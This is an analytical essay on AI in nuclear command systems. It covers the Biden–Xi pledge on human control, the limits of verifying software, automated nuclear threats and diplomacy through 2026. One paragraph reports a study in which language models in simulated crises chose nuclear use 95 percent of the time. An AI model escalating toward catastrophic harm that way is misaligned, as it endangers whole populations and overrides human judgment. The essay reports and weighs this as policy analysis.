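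Lin prefers to judge each use separately. An application is less risky if mistakes would do little harm, civilian industry is developing something similar, and people have time to review the output and can check it against known facts. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and someone can limit the damage when it fails. Predicting which missile part will wear out meets most of these conditions. Judging whether an attack is under way is much riskier, since a mistake could be catastrophic and there may be no time to check the output. Lin still thinks AI could help to resolve conflicting signals faster. His approach is more useful than a general argument for or against "nuclear AI" because it gives a government a reason to accept one program and refuse another.

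AI Frontiers is more dismissive of the popular fear that AI will be given the decision to launch. In a widely reported King's College London study, language models in simulated crises used nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. AI Frontiers replies that real leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that armed forces want AI for finding moving targets, not for hitting large ones they chose years ago. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Public requests may not reveal a secret program, but they suggest where most of the effort is going. AI Frontiers still thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely, but through arms races, misperception and faster weapons rather than through machines deciding to launch.

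The Pentagon's priorities seem to fit that view. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, published in June, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 article and found that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat". Work continued on some of them, including cybersecurity for nuclear command systems, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. This is only partly reassuring, because Shanahan fears that AI will influence a nuclear decision indirectly, including through intelligence analysis. The Pentagon could run that risk even if it put almost no AI in its nuclear systems. A Lawfare podcast in July also described AI entering threat identification and decision support while former nuclear commanders insisted on keeping launch decisions human.

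Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, wants the Pentagon to go further and use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, while keeping people in charge of launches. Staff could do this in peacetime and have weeks to argue over the results, which would meet Lin's test about time for review. This use would do worse on Lin's test about known facts, because no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war.

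Horowitz (2026) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the balance may also shift as armed forces gain experience. On the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), he discussed the risks of machine-speed conflict, particularly for states that cannot count on their nuclear forces surviving a first strike. Nye raised a related concern, without mentioning AI, in the column that the Taipei Times ran on the day he died. He argued that new nuclear arsenals are "soft and vulnerable", which tempts governments to strike early, and that assuming stable command and control is unrealistic in many parts of the world. A government in that position would gain the most from a few extra minutes of warning, but it might also be the least able to tell whether the software providing the warning was right.

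## What did the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons achieve?

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met for the last time on 16 November 2024 in Lima, about four months after Nye's column, and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence does not mention AI, but it was clearly meant to apply to AI, because it comes between a sentence on AI safety and one on developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

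Chinese accounts make the agreement sound broader. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes an "important consensus" on keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control". Read literally, that would cover more than the decision to fire, and might rule out a nuclear-armed underwater drone that steers itself after losing contact with its operators. In March 2024, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, had similarly called for "relevant weapon systems" to be under human control at all times, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. CISS helped run the unofficial talks that preceded the statement, so it has a reason to present the result as important. The narrower American wording is the safer guide to what both leaders accepted.

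### How the two governments got there

The unofficial talks began about five years before Lima, when CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, started bringing together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The experts soon found that they had no shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary, which came out in August 2024. They also found that both sides wanted to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, according to Brookings (2025).

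The presidents' meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023 led to official talks. Experts told reporters at the time that an agreement might include a promise not to use AI in nuclear systems (*Breaking Defense's Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and identified some risks that needed more work, but produced no significant result. The Lima sentence is a much weaker commitment than the one the experts described, since it allows AI anywhere in a nuclear system as long as people control the decision to use the weapons.

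In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, recalls that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly any reasonable person would argue for handing nuclear weapons to AI. Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing, China would show that it differed from its partner. Brookings plausibly credits the unofficial talks with laying the groundwork, but Sullivan thinks such talks cannot replace direct contact between governments.

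China may have changed its mind late. At a White House briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had refused a couple of months earlier to sign a text in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change. He said only that the two countries had not reached this agreement at Woodside and now they had.

He was modest about what the statement would accomplish. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters. He answered "No, obviously not" when one of them asked whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump, who would take office in January, would carry out the agreement.

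### What the statement leaves out

The statement does not define human control, and it clearly rules out only a machine that launches by itself. Suppose an AI system reports an attack and ranks three responses, and the president approves the first one after two minutes. A human has still made the decision. The same would be true if the president had authorized a colonel to fire in the event that the capital was destroyed, though the colonel would have far less information.

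The statement also sets no limits on AI in warning, war planning or targeting, where officers may trust a machine's output too readily. The American pledge of 2022 went further, because it covered the steps that inform a president's decision as well as those that carry it out. Washington got China to agree to a weaker version of what the United States had already promised. The readout does not provide for inspections, exchange of information or a complaints procedure, and it does not mention the experts' glossary. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) noted within days that the statement was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow.

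The retired Chinese general in Nye's May 2024 column saw a chance for the United States and China to define human control. Six months later, Biden and Xi endorsed human control without defining it.

### Did Nye comment on it?

Nye is not known to have commented on the statement. His July 2024 column predates it, and the Aspen Strategy Group released the collection containing that column on 16 October, a month before the Lima meeting. Nye kept writing until his death in May 2025, but three later columns where the statement might have come up do not mention it. In *Anticipating Trump's foreign policy* (2024), published in The Strategist, he predicted that Trump would devalue multilateralism and alliances. In *Why the U.S. Has a Better Hand Than China* (2025), he treated AI as a race in which China was catching up, citing the inexpensive language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. His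 last column is about the spread of nuclear weapons and does not mention AI.

Nye also gave talks in those months, including one to the Public Diplomacy Council of America in January 2025, and may have discussed the statement in one of them. It is not known whether he thought it mattered.

Nye came closest to a verdict in his July column, as printed in the Oman Observer, when he reported "little optimism in Aspen about the prospects for AI arms control". He was describing the mood of a meeting, but he did not dispute it. The Lima statement did not disprove that view. Sullivan classed it as nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it puts them.

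### How Nye thought restraint develops

Nye made his earliest known proposal on the subject, an ambitious one, at a Harvard conference in September 2018. He called for a treaty to control AI in warfare and for international institutions to monitor AI programs in different countries, according to *Professor Joseph Nye addressed the problem of norms for AI*, a brief summary by the hosts at the Michael Dukakis Institute. The wording is theirs. By 2021 he was stressing how hard algorithms are to verify.

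In the 2024 column, Nye found encouragement in the 1968 non-proliferation treaty and the 1978 agreement on nuclear exports. The treaty now has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspects their civilian energy programs. The suppliers agreed to restrain their exports even though some were on opposite sides of the Cold War. Nye thought this "suggests some paths for AI", but he did not list the "obvious differences" that he conceded.

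The treaty came 23 years after the first use of nuclear weapons, and the suppliers took another ten to agree on exports. Given that pace, it would be unfair to dismiss the Lima statement because no treaty has followed in two years.

In his last column, published in the Taipei Times, Nye argues that a nonproliferation regime can constrain governments even when some countries cheat or stay out, provided that countries are better off without the bomb than with it. President John F. Kennedy had expected about 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s, and Nye attributes the much lower number to rules, norms and institutions that discouraged proliferation "haltingly and imperfectly". He adds that once the norms begin to erode, the process may be hard to stop. He was not writing about AI, so applying his argument to the Lima statement is an inference.

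### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

Nuclear inspectors can measure physical material. At a uranium plant, they can weigh what goes in and what comes out, and the operator has to explain any difference.

Software is much harder to inspect. Even if China let American inspectors read the code in one of its command centres, and they confirmed that no launch order could go out without a general's approval, a technician could install a different version that evening. China would probably never let the inspectors in, because the code would show an enemy how to attack the system. Procedures would also be difficult to check, because inspectors could see that an officer sits at the console but not whether the officer would overrule the machine in a crisis.

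Sullivan makes a similar argument. He writes that other countries can detect missiles and warheads by their signatures, and that the IAEA has long experience in policing the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. There is no comparable line for AI, because a model that helps with scientific research may also help with killing people. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* also acknowledges that restrictions on AI would be hard to verify, and recommends that countries limit themselves. Such limits don't require inspections, but they do little to reassure a rival.

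The 1978 export guidelines aren't a good model for preventing automated launch either. Suppliers can refuse to sell foreign equipment that a country may need to build a bomb. But a country that already has nuclear weapons could automate their launch with simple computers it owns, so withholding advanced chips would not stop it.

Partial success would also be worth much less here than in Nye's example. If a few countries out of 191 get the bomb, the treaty has still kept most countries from trying. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and one badly designed launch system in any of them could start a war. Having one such system is still better than having three, so an imperfect norm would be worth something.

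The best reason to think that a pledge could work without inspections is that leaders may not want an automatic launch system anyway. They want to keep the decision for themselves, and those who mistrust a rival's software have good reason to mistrust their own.

### Why a government might want to automate its threats

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a government might want such a system after all, because ordinary nuclear threats can be hard to believe. If Russia threatened to attack Britain with nuclear weapons, Britain could reply that it would retaliate and destroy Russia too. It would be irrational for Russia to carry out its threat, so Britain might not believe it. The taboo against using nuclear weapons makes the threat even harder to believe.

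Automation could change this because a Russian leader would make the irrational choice in advance, by switching the system on, and would not have to make it when the time came. Throwing your steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken works the same way, since the other driver can no longer hope that you will swerve.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on members of the British parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they help Estonia. Participants found the threat more credible when Russia implemented it through automation, and they were more willing to back down. Including politicians matters because studies of nuclear crises often have to rely on members of the public who will never have a say in one.

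The experiment doesn't show that automated threats would succeed. Survey respondents lose nothing by giving up Estonia, whereas a real government would have to answer to its allies and might attack the launch system instead. Russia would also have to convince NATO that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off. It could hardly prove this by publishing the code, so the difficulty of inspecting software would weaken an automated threat, as it weakens a promise of human control. But these problems might not deter a government desperate enough to try the threat, and if NATO mistook it for a bluff, the result could be nuclear war.

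During the Cold War the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, not to threaten neighbours. Because a person still had to act, such a system might comply with the Lima statement, which does not specify who must be in control. Schwartz and Horowitz cite two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack.

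An automatic system strengthens a threat by making it more likely to be carried out, which also makes disaster more likely. This is a version of Nye's usability paradox, although he never discussed automated threats. The Lima statement is therefore more useful than it first appears, because Biden and Xi renounced something that a government might one day be tempted to do. But that temptation would be greatest in a crisis, when a government could most easily ignore a sentence in a meeting readout.

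### Where things stood in late 2026

According to AI Frontiers, section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 "calls for" keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. AI Frontiers lists it among laws and agreements that prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions, but calling for a human in the loop is weaker than prohibiting such decisions. The law also doesn't bind other countries.

Washington and Beijing have kept talking under Trump, but mostly about other dangers. During the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed to sit down and discuss AI. The former ambassador Nicholas Burns thought this little-noticed agreement might prove the most important result of the summit, as he explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn’t Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*. By his account, the immediate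 worry was what Anthropic's Mythos model meant for cybersecurity, not who controls nuclear weapons. AI was on the agenda again when Xi visited the White House in September, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

Getting Russia to join is harder. In the spring of 2024, an analyst quoted by GZERO Media suggested that Moscow might want to treat human control as one item in a wider negotiation with Washington over nuclear and non-nuclear security. If so, Russia may have little reason to make the promise without getting something in return. Russia also blocked formal negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, and it is unclear whether it would accept a pledge limited to nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz use Russia as their example of a country that might automate its threats.

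Meanwhile, the nuclear agreements to which Nye looked have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. That year's review conference of the non-proliferation treaty ended without an agreed document, and France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists these setbacks and expresses doubt that the treaties of the superpower era can be rebuilt with three nuclear "peers" instead of two.

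Even so, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks there may be more room for agreement on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on most other AI or nuclear questions. It has started a project to find measures that Beijing, different political leaders in Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. This optimism is reasonable for promises that require little sacrifice, such as keeping a human in charge, since no country has to give up a warhead to do that. Limits on AI in early warning would be harder to negotiate because each side would fear giving up an advantage.

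But those limits would address more of the danger. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI tools may distort the information and choices presented to decision-makers, and argues that governments can no longer deal with AI and nuclear war separately. Brookings has also continued its work with Chinese experts. In its *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, an American and a Chinese author each suggest steps their governments could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Sullivan wants senior officials to hold such discussions regularly. They could start by deciding whether a president who approves a machine's recommendation after two minutes is in control of the decision.
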